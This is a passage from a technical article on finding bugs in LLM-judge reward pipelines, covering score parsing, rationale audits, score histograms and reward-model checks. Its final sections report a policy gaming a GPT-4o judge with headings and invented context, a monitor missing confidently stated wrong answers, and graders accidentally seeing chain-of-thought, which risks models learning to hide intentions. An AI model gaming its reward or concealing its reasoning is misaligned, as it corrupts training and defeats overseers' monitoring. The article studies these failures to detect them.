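The last five tests correspond to wrong maths answers. Four imitate the extraction failures in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, and the fifth, "Score: (1-10)", imitates a judge that copies the template without filling it in. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, treats the equivalent unfilled template, "A/B/Tie", as invalid.

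The pattern suggested earlier, which looks for "Score:", allows asterisks and reads the last labelled number, would fail several of these tests. It would miss the scores in brackets and boxes and the one with asterisks before the colon, and it would read "7-8" as 7. A developer doesn't have to support every format, but the test set should require "no score" for the unsupported ones, so that the parser can't return a wrong number.

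Developers can reasonably disagree about how to parse replies with two scores. The parser in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of how a judge's setup changes its verdicts, uses the judge's final statement, as the table does. *PRIMEAPE* rejects conflicting verdicts. This loses some valid scores but is safer if the judge might quote the response after giving its own score.

A parser that always returned 7 would pass the first twelve tests, so they need to run again with every score from 1 to 10, especially 10. *Inside the Unfair Judge* gives the score pattern as `([1-9]|10)`. Python tries regex alternatives from left to right, so this pattern matches only the 1 in "10" unless something after it requires the number to end there. The study's code presumably has such a check, since it counts out-of-range numbers as failures, but anyone who copied only the pattern would read a 10, the best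 grade, as a 1, the worst.

Decimal scales can cause a similar parsing error. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), the prompt allowed only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, but 8.0% of one judge's scores fell between those values. A pattern that looks for the five permitted numbers could match the 0 in "0.6". The test set should include an in-between value and require the parser to return either the exact number or no score.

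### Testing the ends and the direction of the scale

The next tests run the judge's text through the parser and the scale mapping, then check the final reward. The table shows the rewards that different implementations would give for three scores.

| What the code does | `Score: 1` | `Score: 7` | `Score: 10` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converts correctly | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Divides by 10 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |
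| Clamps the score to 0–1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assumes a 1-to-5 scale and clamps | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reads the 10 as a 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Reverses the scale | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

Testing only a score of 10 would miss three of the five bugs. Testing both ends of the scale would still miss the wrong-scale bug, which only shows up in the scores between them. If the false 10s in UltraFeedback came from a parser or a scale mapping, a test with a score of 1 might well have caught them.

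The direction test should extend to the data that training uses. For DPO, the response scored 10 must be the chosen one and the response scored 1 the rejected one. For GRPO, the first must have a positive advantage and the second a negative one. This also catches code that converts the scores correctly but sorts them backwards.

All of these tests assume that the judge uses 10 as the best grade. Checking that requires sending the real judge one good response and one terrible one. A similar test could have caught OpenAI's reversed reward.

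A correct score can also end up with the wrong response, as when an extra paragraph shifted a list of ratings in distilabel. Tests with one response at a time can't detect this, but a test with four responses and four different scores can, especially if one rationale has two paragraphs and one score is missing.

Passing a test set doesn't show how often the parser fails in use. Huang and Liu (2026), in *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance*, ran a small test of this kind on their maths checker, and it accepted 247 of 248 forms. But 201 of the 248 were the reference answers themselves, so only 47 tested a rewrite. Huang and Liu point out that the result doesn't estimate the error rate on real outputs or show whether the checker accepts wrong answers.

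The main gap is formats that nobody thought to include. A new judge model may write scores in a new way, and a policy may learn to write responses that lead the judge to do so. Developers can reduce the gap by reading a sample of real replies, especially those the parser couldn't handle, and adding each new format to the tests. The sample has to include long prompts and every judge and criterion in use, because in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* missing scores clustered in particular judges and criteria and, for one judge, in longer prompts.

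## Checking the score against the judge's rationale

A test set covers only the reply formats that someone anticipated. Once developers have real grades, they can also check them against the judge's rationale, which usually implies a grade. For example, a 10 is inconsistent with a rationale in which the judge calls the answer useless. Argilla noticed the false 10s in UltraFeedback this way, then used a sentiment classifier to look for more.

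The check needs a second reader, which can be a person, a small classifier or a large language model. This reader decides only whether the rationale supports the recorded score, not whether the response deserved it. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five language models whether programs met their written requirements. They then gave each verdict and explanation to GPT-4o and told it not to judge the code itself. GPT-4o labelled each pair consistent, contradictory or unclear, and added a short piece of evidence that a person could look up.

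### Hiding the score from the reader

Jin and Chen showed GPT-4o the verdict, but a developer can instead hide the score and have the reader guess it from the rationale. In the first example, the rationale said that response A named two of three causes of the First World War and got the year wrong. Someone who saw only that rationale might guess a 4 or a 5. A stored 4 would fit, but a stored 10 would be at least five points off. The developer can sort all the rows by the gap between the guessed and stored scores and read those with the largest gaps first. Hiding the score also prevents it from influencing the guess.

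*PRIMEAPE* had people read 390 rationales from judges comparing two responses and say which response the judge preferred, without seeing the prompt or the responses. When two people read the same rationale, they agreed 92% of the time. A natural language inference model, a small model that estimates whether one text implies another, also inferred the preferences by testing each rationale against statements such as "Response A is better than Response B." It matched the human readers on 72% of the rationales.

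The small model matched people on 95% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales but only 54% of Qwen3-32B's, though each figure rests on only a few dozen rationales. In Yoruba, it chose A for all 13 rationales in which people called B the best in every respect. A developer who used such a model to compare judges or languages could easily mistake the model's own errors for a parsing bug.

### What a large auditor found

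Zhang and colleagues used an auditor to compare different ways of instructing a judge. They trained two small policies on medical and science questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, giving eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. For each judgement saved from training, the auditor, a larger model (GPT-OSS-120B), received the response, the rubric criterion, and the judge's rationale and verdict.

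Under the auditor's prompt, the rationale for a "true" verdict had to support every required part of the criterion, and the rationale for a "false" verdict had to identify at least one part that was missing, contradicted or insufficient. A rationale too vague to support the verdict counted as inconsistent. For ratings from 0 to 10, the auditor accepted any score that was "a reasonable numerical summary" of the rationale. It was also instructed not to object merely because it would have graded the answer differently.

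The table compares three changes with the standard setup, in which the judge assessed one criterion per call and wrote a rationale followed by true or false.

| Change to the judge's instructions | Consistency of rationale and verdict | Benchmark comparisons in which the trained policy did better |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | lower in 7 of 8 settings | 10 of 16 |
| Verdict before the rationale | higher in 7 of 8 settings | 12 of 16 |
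| All criteria in one call | much lower for Qwen2.5-3B, mixed for GPT-OSS-20B | 6 of 16 |

Ratings are harder to keep consistent because a rationale has to match one of eleven scores instead of one of two. The auditor also used a different prompt for ratings, which may explain part of the difference.

Putting the verdict first probably helps because the judge then writes its rationale to justify a decision it has already made. This helps find parser bugs, since the rationale supports the score the judge wrote, even if the parser recorded a different one. But putting the verdict first conflicts with the earlier advice to let a judge reason before it grades. These judges answered one narrow question at a time, so the result may not apply to an overall grade from 1 to 10.

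Zhang and colleagues conclude that better judgements don't always lead to better training, and ratings are the clearest example. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, measured against the combined judgements of three stronger models. Yet the policies trained on ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings produce fewer ties. Many of the gains were small. On HealthBench, for example, one policy's score rose from 0.158 to 0.164, which is less than the variation between repeated runs with true-or-false verdicts.

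A low consistency rate is therefore a poor reason to abandon a judging format. The rate is more useful as a baseline. If a judge's rate falls suddenly after someone edits the parser, the parser is probably the cause.

### Judges that contradict themselves

Ordinary misjudgements rarely set off this check, because a judge that picks the wrong response usually writes a rationale supporting it. When a judge's verdict in *PRIMEAPE* was wrong, human readers could recover that wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the right one from only 2%. High consistency between verdicts and rationales is therefore no evidence that a judge is right.

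Judges do sometimes contradict themselves, though. Jin and Chen had each model review more than 1,400 programs under two prompts that asked for an explanation. GPT-4o found contradictions in roughly 2% to 6% of the replies from the four models below.

| Judge | Contradictions | Rejected the code, but the explanation approved it | Accepted the code, but the explanation found fault |
|---|---|---|---|
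| GPT-4o | 61 | 93% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 27% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 12% | 88% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | 28% | 72% |

GPT-4o has the fewest contradictions here, but it was also the model used to check for them, and it may have applied a looser standard to its own writing. Some of the contradictions could also be extraction errors, since the study's code had to extract a yes or no from each reply.

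False 10s produce high scores beside harsh rationales. A judge like Gemini 2.0 Flash produces the same pattern without a parsing bug, so a few such cases would be weak evidence of one. They would be much more suspicious from a judge like GPT-4o, whose contradictions are nearly all low scores beside favorable rationales.

Some scores that seem to contradict their rationales are only lenient. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models mark real high-school students' maths exams. One student made a mistake in the first lines of a trigonometry problem, writing 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro called this a "Major Error" in its rationale but gave the answer 11 points out of 14, while an expert gave it 2. According to the rationale, the later steps earned credit because they followed from the wrong formula. A sentiment classifier might flag this case, but an auditor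 could reasonably judge the score too generous yet consistent with the rationale.

In another case, Gemini's rationale listed a skipped part of a proof and a wrong sum in a student's answer, but Gemini still gave 10 points where the expert gave 5. In the rationale, it awarded 6 points for one part and 4 for the other. If a judge itemises its marks like this, a few lines of code can add them up and compare the total with the stored score, so this check doesn't need an auditor.

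Training can also make judges contradict themselves less. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) check whether each rationale is valid and consistent with its verdict, then train the judge to prefer the better-supported of two judgements, even when both reach the correct verdict. They report more accurate verdicts and better rationales. A judge trained this way should cause fewer false alarms.

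### Going back to the raw reply

To separate a parsing bug from a self-contradiction, open the judge's saved reply and find the score it actually wrote. A person can do this, or a second model that only has to copy the score. The suspect parser can't, because it would repeat its own mistake. If the pipeline has rescaled the scores, the developer also has to convert the stored value back first. Suppose the stored score is 10 and the rationale is harsh:

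| What the raw reply shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| "Score: 1" | the parser or the scale mapping |
| "Score: 10", in a few scattered cases | the judge contradicted itself |
| "Score: 10" beside most harsh rationales, and low scores beside kind ones | the judge treats 1 as the best grade |
| A rationale that describes a different answer | the code attached the reply to the wrong response |

If the raw replies exist, running a second, independently written parser over all of them costs less than using the auditor and catches most misreadings directly. But two parsers can share a mistake, and neither would detect a judge that grades in the wrong direction or a reply attached to the wrong response. The rationale can reveal all of these errors. It may also be the only evidence left if the raw replies are missing, as was apparently the case for UltraFeedback.

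If the judge's raw reply isn't available, a developer can ask the judge to grade the response again. The new grade will usually be enough to distinguish a 1 from a 10, but not scores that are closer together, because the judges tested by Girrbach and colleagues often changed their grade from one run to the next.

### Why most flags can be wrong

If parsing bugs affect only a small share of scores, even a good auditor's flags are unreliable. Suppose 0.8% of the scores are wrong, which is roughly UltraFeedback's share if Argilla's estimate of 2,000 problem cases is right. Suppose also, for illustration, that the auditor flags 90% of the wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones.

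Out of 10,000 scores, 80 are wrong and the auditor flags 72 of them. It also flags 992 of the 9,920 correct scores. Only 72 of its 1,064 flags are right, or about 7%. In general, if a share $p$ of the scores is wrong, and the auditor flags a share $c$ of the wrong scores and a share $f$ of the correct ones, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}.$$

The easiest way to raise this share is to audit only the scores where errors are common. In UltraFeedback, about 18% of the prompts whose best score was 9 or more had a suspected false 10, so the same imaginary auditor would get a much higher share by checking only those prompts.

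| | All responses | Best responses with a score of 9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Scores to audit | 255,864 | 9,964 |
| Share that is wrong | 0.8% | 18% |
| Wrong scores flagged | about 1,840 | about 1,610 |
| Correct scores flagged | about 25,400 | about 820 |
| Share of flags that are right | 7% | 66% |

The auditor reads 4% of the responses, finds nearly as many wrong scores, and raises far fewer false alarms. The 18% figure is rough because it comes from the sentiment search. This audit would miss any incorrect scores of 8.0 or 7.5, and it requires a developer to know which scores to check.

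A better auditor would be of limited help because it would still flag the judge's genuine contradictions. If the auditor made no mistakes but the judge contradicted itself in 2% of its replies, then per 10,000 scores the auditor would flag all 80 bugs and 198 contradictions, so only 29% of its flags would be bugs. Separating the bugs from the contradictions requires checking the raw replies.

Requiring two auditors to agree also helps less than one might expect. If their mistakes were independent, both would flag 81% of the wrong scores and 1% of the correct ones, and about 40% of the scores they both flagged would actually be wrong. If the second auditor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, that share would fall to about 12%.

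The assumed 10% is not especially pessimistic, because the human readers in *PRIMEAPE* failed to recover the judge's verdict from 13–15% of its rationales, often because they couldn't tell what the verdict was. A developer can measure the auditor's rates by taking a few hundred scores that a person has confirmed, changing half of them the way a bug might, and counting the flags in each half.

The total number of flags can also reveal a bug, even if nobody knows which flags are right. A reversed scale would make most scores contradict their rationales. If the auditor flagged 90% of these mismatches, 20 rows would produce about 18 flags instead of the usual 2. A bug that affects 0.8% of scores is much harder to detect this way. In 10,000 rows, it raises the expected number of flags from 1,000 to 1,064, and chance alone can move the total by 60.

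### Errors the check can't see

This check requires a rationale, and some judges omit it even when the prompt asks for one. When *PRIMEAPE* requested five verdicts with five rationales in a single call, an average of 10% of the rationales were missing, and 24% were missing for Llama 3.1 70B. With one verdict per call, the average was 1.3%.

Asking the judge for a rationale can change its grades. In Jin and Chen's study, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs in one benchmark when it answered only yes or no, and 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer. Mistral's rate fell from 35.9% to 31.1%. Comparing a few hundred grades with and without rationales before changing the template can help show whether a given judge is affected.

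A developer could instead compare the scores with the same judge's choices between pairs of responses, which needs no rationale. But Wang and colleagues found that judges often disagree with themselves here too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) averaged two scores for each answer and still found widespread conflicts with the judge's direct comparisons. A bug that affected 0.8% of scores would not stand out among these conflicts.

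A truncated rationale can mislead the auditor, as when the old distilabel parser cut off the criticism after a colon. If the judge gives its verdict first, a token limit will cut off the rationale but not the score, so the parser reports no failure and the auditor sees only part of the argument. The sentiment classifier in dvsrepo's thread also read only the first 512 tokens. If the reader has to guess the score, the developer should remove only the score from the reply.

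Checking a score against its rationale rarely reveals small errors. If the parser turns a 7 into an 8, almost any rationale that fits one will fit the other, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly told their auditor to allow small differences. The check will also usually miss a parser that truncates 7.5 to 7, or a default score of 0.5 beside a lukewarm rationale. These errors can still change which response wins a close comparison. Formatting tests and a second parser are much better at finding them.

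An auditor can also make the same mistakes as the judge. The five best judges in *PRIMEAPE* agreed with one another more than with people. When one of them was wrong, another was wrong on 69% of the same comparisons, compared with 38% overall. Using an auditor from another company may not help much, since judges from the same model family agreed about as often as judges from different families. These were mistakes about the responses, so hiding the response from the auditor should remove some of the risk. Zhang and colleagues showed the auditor the response, which may have been necessary for checking detailed criteria but also lets the auditor grade the answer again.

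A parser also has to extract the score from the auditor's reply. If the developer reuses the judge's parser, the same bug can corrupt both scores and make them agree.

### Comparing the cost

*PRIMEAPE* gives a rough price for language model calls. Its 396,900 judge calls across twelve models cost at least an estimated $660, or about $1.70 per thousand. Its human annotators earned an average of $25 an hour and took 12 minutes per example, so an example cost about $5. But for each example they checked facts and wrote five rationales. At the same wage, if reading one rationale and guessing its score takes a minute, each check costs about 42 cents.

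| Reader | All 255,864 responses | The 9,964 with high scores | A sample of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier on the developer's own computer | a little computing time | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| Language-model auditor | $425 | $17 | 33 cents |
| Person, at a minute each | $107,000 | $4,150 | $83 |

A language-model auditor is cheap enough that it's hard to justify relying on a sentiment classifier, which measures only tone. A classifier still makes sense for quickly ranking a very large dataset, or during training, where an extra call for every grade would slow each update. Most of the work is in following up the auditor's flags. At a minute each, the roughly 27,000 flags from the full audit in the example would take a person more than 450 hours, compared with about 40 hours for the 2,400 flags from the high scores. A program that finds the score in the raw reply can check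 most of the flags instead.

For a new pipeline, the best first purchase is probably the $83 sample of 200 rationales, half from the highest scores and half from the lowest. A person reading them would notice a reversed scale within minutes.

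## Checking the distribution of scores

Counting how often each score occurs takes seconds, while reading 200 rationales takes a person more than three hours. Counting also works when the judge gives no rationale. A bar chart of the counts, called a histogram, can expose many of the bugs described so far, because a bug often moves many scores to the same value.

### The pattern each bug leaves

| Bug | Pattern in the scores | Innocent explanation |
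|---|---|---|
| Records a default for unreadable replies | a spike at one value | the judge likes that score |
| Clamps scores to a range that is too small | a pile-up at the limit | many excellent responses |
| Reads "8/10" as 10 | too many 10s | a lenient judge |
| Reads 10 as 1 | no 10s, and extra 1s | a strict judge |
| Skips the conversion | impossible values, such as 7 on a scale from 0 to 1 | none |
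| Mixes two scales | two humps | easy and hard prompts |
| Reverses the scale | most scores near the bottom | a weak policy |
| Attaches scores to the wrong responses | no change | – |

Impossible values are the easiest pattern to check for, because a list of the distinct values is enough. If a judge gives whole grades from 1 to 10 and the code maps them to 0–1, only ten rewards are possible: 0, 0.11, 0.22 and so on up to 1. A reward of 0.5 would need a grade of 5.5, so any 0.5 must be a default or an error. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same default would look like a real grade, because a 3 maps to exactly 0.5.

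If someone merges a dataset where most grades are 4 out of 5 with one where most are 8 out of 10, and the code divides everything by 10, the rewards will form two humps, around 0.4 and 0.8. Plotting each dataset separately would show whether the humps come from different datasets.

If the judge gives both an overall score and ratings for separate qualities, the two should rise together. A negative correlation across the whole dataset suggests that the code has reversed one of them. As with the sentiment scores for UltraFeedback, a few errors won't make the correlation negative, but they can show up in the average component rating at each overall score. Suppose responses with an overall 9 average 4.6 out of 5 on the components. Of 400 responses with an overall 10, 300 are correct and average 4.8, and 100 are errors and average 1.5. Together the 10s average 3.98, when they should average more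 than the 9s.

UltraFeedback has both kinds of grade, so this comparison could have pointed to its false 10s without anyone reading a rationale. The comparison has to use averages over many responses, though, because GPT-4's two grades for the same response often disagreed.

### Comparing a new batch with a trusted one

A histogram is easier to interpret next to one from a batch that someone has already checked. In this invented example, the checked batch is very large. The new batch has 1,000 scores, and a parsing bug has turned a random 3% of them into 10s. To keep the example simple, the new counts contain no other random variation.

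| Score | Trusted share | Expected count | New count | Contribution to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 2% | 20 | 19 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3% | 30 | 29 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 5% | 50 | 49 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 8% | 80 | 78 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 12% | 120 | 116 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 21% | 210 | 204 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 30% | 300 | 291 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 14% | 140 | 135 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 4% | 40 | 69 | 21.03 |

The last column is for a chi-squared test, which adds up the squared differences between the observed counts $O_k$ and the expected counts $E_k$, each divided by the expected count:

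$$\chi^2 = \sum_k \frac{(O_k - E_k)^2}{E_k}$$

Here the total is 21.9. With ten possible scores, chance alone produces a total above 16.9 in one batch out of 20 and above 21.7 in one out of 100, so this batch deserves a closer look. Nearly all of the total comes from the 10s, so the developer can start with those replies.

The average score would have been much less useful. It rises only from 6.99 to 7.08, and chance alone would move it that far in more than one batch out of ten.

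To find the smallest detectable error, suppose a bug moves a share $c$ of all scores to a value that normally has a share $q$. In a batch of $n$ scores, the count at that value rises by about $nc(1-q)$, while its normal random variation has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{nq(1-q)}$. If an alarm goes off at three standard deviations, the bug has to affect at least

$$c = 3\sqrt{\frac{q}{n(1-q)}}$$

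of the scores to have an even chance of setting it off.

| Normal share of the affected score | 1,000 scores | 10,000 scores | 100,000 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| 4% | 1.9% | 0.61% | 0.19% |
| 30% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.62% |

Errors are harder to detect when they produce a common score. If a default value equals the score the judge gives most often, it could replace one score in twenty in a batch of 1,000 and still go unnoticed.

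These limits assume that the scores are independent, which isn't true if the batch contains several responses to each prompt. With eight responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, 1,000 scores carry about as much information as 222 independent ones. The detectable error is then roughly twice as large, and a test that ignores the correlation will raise too many false alarms. Using one response per prompt avoids the problem.

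The trusted batch also has to be large. If it too had only 1,000 scores, its random variation would matter as much as the new batch's. The correct version of the test would then give a total of about 8 and miss the 3% error.

In practice, real changes in the scores are a bigger problem than random variation. The histogram shifts when the policy improves, the prompts get harder or the judge's provider updates the model. UltraFeedback's false 10s, which affected about 0.7% of its responses, would have been easy to detect by comparison with a reliable histogram, but the dataset was new and nobody had one.

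A developer can remove most of these changes by keeping the input fixed. After editing the parser, the developer can run the new code on a few thousand saved judge replies. Every score should be the same as before unless the edit was meant to change it, so even one unexplained difference is worth investigating. To check for changes in the judge, the developer can have it regrade a fixed set of responses every week. Individual grades will vary, but the histogram should stay about the same.

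### Ties and identical groups

GRPO learns only from score differences within a group of responses to the same prompt, and a histogram of the whole batch doesn't show which scores belong to the same group. Zhang and colleagues use two measures of how often rewards within a group are identical. The *tie rate* is the share of response pairs within a group that have identical rewards, averaged over all groups. The *uniformity rate* is the share of groups in which every response has the same reward.

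They give the example of a group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. Eight responses make 28 pairs, and the six 0.8s make 15 tied pairs, so the tie rate is 15/28, or 53.6%. The group doesn't count towards the uniformity rate because its rewards aren't all the same.

Suppose these rewards came from grades of 8, 6 and 0 on a 0–10 scale, and someone replaced the division by 10 with a clamp to 0–1.

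| Grades | What the code does | Rewards | Tied pairs | All identical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| six 8s, a 6 and a 0 | divides by 10 | six 0.8s, a 0.6 and a 0 | 15 of 28 (53.6%) | no |
| six 8s, a 6 and a 0 | clamps | seven 1s and a 0 | 21 of 28 (75%) | no |
| six 8s, a 6 and a 1 | clamps | eight 1s | 28 of 28 (100%) | yes |

In the second row, the response graded 6 goes from an advantage of −0.28 to +0.38, so training now encourages it. In the third row, the policy learns nothing from the group. Across a batch, clamping would make all the scores equal in every group without a 0, and the uniformity rate would jump.

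A bug can also lower both rates, which looks like an improvement. In the earlier example of eight equally good responses, two of which get a default score, the tie rate falls from 100% to 57% and the group is no longer uniform.

The tie rate can also reveal that scores are attached to the wrong responses, an error that leaves the histogram unchanged. With the trusted shares in the earlier example, two randomly chosen scores match 18% of the time. Scores for the same prompt should match more often because the responses tend to be similar in quality. If the code shuffled scores across prompts, the tie rate would fall to about 18%. If it shuffled them only within each prompt, neither the tie rate nor the histogram would change.

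### Judges that like the same few scores

Judges produce spikes and ties even when there is no bug. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judge models grade the chosen and rejected responses to 5,000 prompts. On a scale from 1 to 10, the chosen responses often averaged above 8, and with some judges even the rejected ones averaged between 7 and 8, so a cluster of scores near the top is normal.

They also measured how often each judge agreed with GPT-4's preference, counting ties first as wrong and then as right. The difference between the two figures is the share of pairs that tied.

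| Judge | Ties on a 1–5 scale | Ties on a 1–10 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 51.8% | 44.2% |
| Phi-4 | 62.2% | 39.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 69.0% | 33.8% |

A developer who switched from Llama to Qwen on the longer scale would see ties rise from 27% to 44% without any bug. All 12 judges had fewer ties on the longer scale, but the size of the drop varied a lot. A general rule such as "investigate if more than 40% of pairs tie" would flag some working pipelines and miss bugs in others, so each combination of judge, prompt and scale needs its own baseline.

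The rates can also change for legitimate reasons during training. As a policy improves, more groups consist entirely of good answers, so the uniformity rate rises. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 lowered the uniformity rate in seven of eight settings.

Choosing the best of four responses also makes scores pile up at 10, because it raises the share of genuine 10s among the chosen responses, just as it raised the share of false 10s in UltraFeedback. A developer should therefore plot all the scores as well as those of the chosen responses.

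As with a suspicious rationale, you can check the judge's saved replies to see whether a spike comes from the judge or the code. Reading ten replies is usually enough.

### Asking a second reward model

Preference pairs can also be checked by scoring both responses with a separate reward model and seeing whether the chosen one scores higher. *When Data is the Algorithm*, a 2025 audit, did this for five public datasets with a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. The reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the pairs in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. Agreement was higher in the fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, possibly because a syntax error or a missing feature makes the worse program easy to spot.

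According to the audit, some choices may have been arbitrary or between nearly identical responses. In HelpSteer, for example, the reward model often gave both responses about the same score. A brief comparison with another reward model gave similar results.

If the reward model disagrees with 20–30% of the labels, some of those labels may still be right, because the reward model makes mistakes too, and on a close pair neither answer may be clearly better. Labels it agrees with may also be wrong, because the labeling model and the reward model may both favor long answers, or the reward model may have been trained on the same faulty pairs.

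The overall agreement rate is good at revealing a complete reversal and poor at revealing a small one. If the reward model agrees with a share $a$ of the correctly ordered pairs, and a bug reverses a random share $c$ of them, the new agreement rate is

$$a(1-c) + (1-a)c = a - c(2a-1).$$

If the agreement rate is 75%, reversing every pair would lower it to 25%, which would be obvious. Reversing 2.8% of pairs, the estimated share reversed in UltraFeedback, would lower it only to 73.6%. That is an ordinary rate for a public dataset, and checking more pairs wouldn't reveal the problem unless the developer knew what the rate should have been.

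The size of each disagreement is more useful. A false 10 on an empty answer should produce a large gap in favour of the rejected response, whereas two nearly identical answers should produce a small one. A developer can sort the pairs by this gap and read the fifty with the largest gaps. This would find only the errors that the reward model can detect, but it takes only about an hour.

Deleting every pair the reward model disagrees with is riskier. The researchers built a smaller dataset from all five datasets, keeping pairs that had good prompts, agreed with the reward model and had a high-scoring chosen response. A Llama model trained on it averaged 54.16 across 14 benchmarks, barely above the 53.96 from the best original dataset, and did slightly worse on code and instruction-following. Adding back about 20,000 pairs, mostly for maths and code, raised the average to 56.04. A filter can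 remove useful pairs along with the errors, and the researchers report that filtering by the reward model alone is not enough.

### A sudden jump that came from the judge

When rewards can only be 0 or 1, the main thing to watch is the share of 1s. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case from April 2026 in which this share jumped. Su was training four models with four mixtures of rewards, 16 runs in all. GPT-4o compared answers with a reference, and the code recorded 1 for "correct" and 0 for anything else.

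The results looked normal in 15 of the 16 runs. In the other, Qwen3-4B trained only on questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. After about 400 steps, its judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. On HotpotQA it rose from about 30% to about 95%.

A jump like this could easily come from a parser that had started reading every verdict as "correct". For example, a simple text search for "CORRECT" would also match "INCORRECT". Su ran several tests to find the cause.

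The first check was to search each response for the reference answer or its significant words. In a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% of the responses contained the reference. Of the 47 marked correct, about 40 (85%) lacked it. Before this training, one out of eight responses marked correct lacked it. Su doesn't explain why the fixed sample gave 31.3% when the training curve had reached about 95%, but the rewards were clearly wrong in both.

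Su then had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times. On average, it marked 33.1% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. This small spread rules out an unlucky grading run but not a parsing bug, because faulty code would usually produce the same error in every run.

On HotpotQA, 59% of the unusual run's responses contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section. Su therefore used GPT-4o, and later GPT-5, to add headings and bullet points to responses without changing the answers, then had GPT-4o grade the responses again.

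| Responses | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, before training | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| SimpleQA, unusual run | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| HotpotQA, before training | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| HotpotQA, unusual run | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

The reformatted answers from the original model did much better, although the grading code hadn't changed. Together with the 15 normal runs, this suggests that the problem was in the judge rather than the parser. A parser that misread "incorrect" would have affected the other runs too. The judge's reply was also limited to ten tokens, so the style of a response could do little to change the text the parser read. Comparing a few dozen of GPT-4o's verdicts with the recorded rewards would have tested this most directly, but Su doesn't report doing so.

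The evidence that formatting alone inflated the judge's scores is weaker. GPT-4o and GPT-5 may have corrected some answers while reformatting them, which would also explain why GPT-5 produced larger gains. Rerunning the reference search on the reformatted answers would test this. An invented "Key context" section also changes the content by adding false evidence. GPT-4o's reformatting raised the unusual run's SimpleQA score by 10 points, which doesn't fit Su's view that the policy had already learned the style the judge scores highest.

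Su replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and hasn't seen the problem since, in what the post describes as many more configurations. That is encouraging, but the problem had appeared in only one of 16 runs. If the new prompt were just as easy to exploit, the chance of never seeing the problem would fall below 5% only after about 47 runs.

Automatic monitors can miss this kind of failure. Anthropic tested the monitor it uses during reinforcement learning on examples of policies exploiting their rewards. In about 90% of the examples, the monitor detected the exploit often enough for it to count as a severe problem. One example it didn't reliably detect was a policy that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

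### Searching the logs of old training runs

Some faults give the grader the wrong input but leave the scores looking normal. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought* (CoT), before they answer. Developers read it for signs of misbehaviour and usually try to keep it from graders, because a model that loses reward for what it writes there may learn to hide its intentions.

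OpenAI built a program to detect this mistake and ran it on past training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the program found that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training episodes in question.

OpenAI found no clear effect on the grades. But as Redwood Research points out, two versions of a grader with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so the comparison could miss a 1% effect. In a very large training run, an effect that small might still matter.

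Anthropic made a similar mistake. In April 2026, it disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected three kinds of task and had also occurred in the training of the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, someone could probably have found the error by reading 100 random inputs to the reward code. If 8% of inputs are faulty, there is a more than 99.9% chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one, though the reader has to know what to look for. The chance would have been below 1% for an earlier leak that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples.

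Anthropic later found more leaks, at times after believing that almost all of them were gone. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes estimates from Anthropic's August report that put the leaks at 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for the newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Redwood Research also suggests a test that could run automatically on far more than 100 episodes. A program changes only the reasoning text in a saved episode and grades it again. If the reward changes by more than it normally would between two gradings of the same unchanged episode, the grader can probably see the reasoning.
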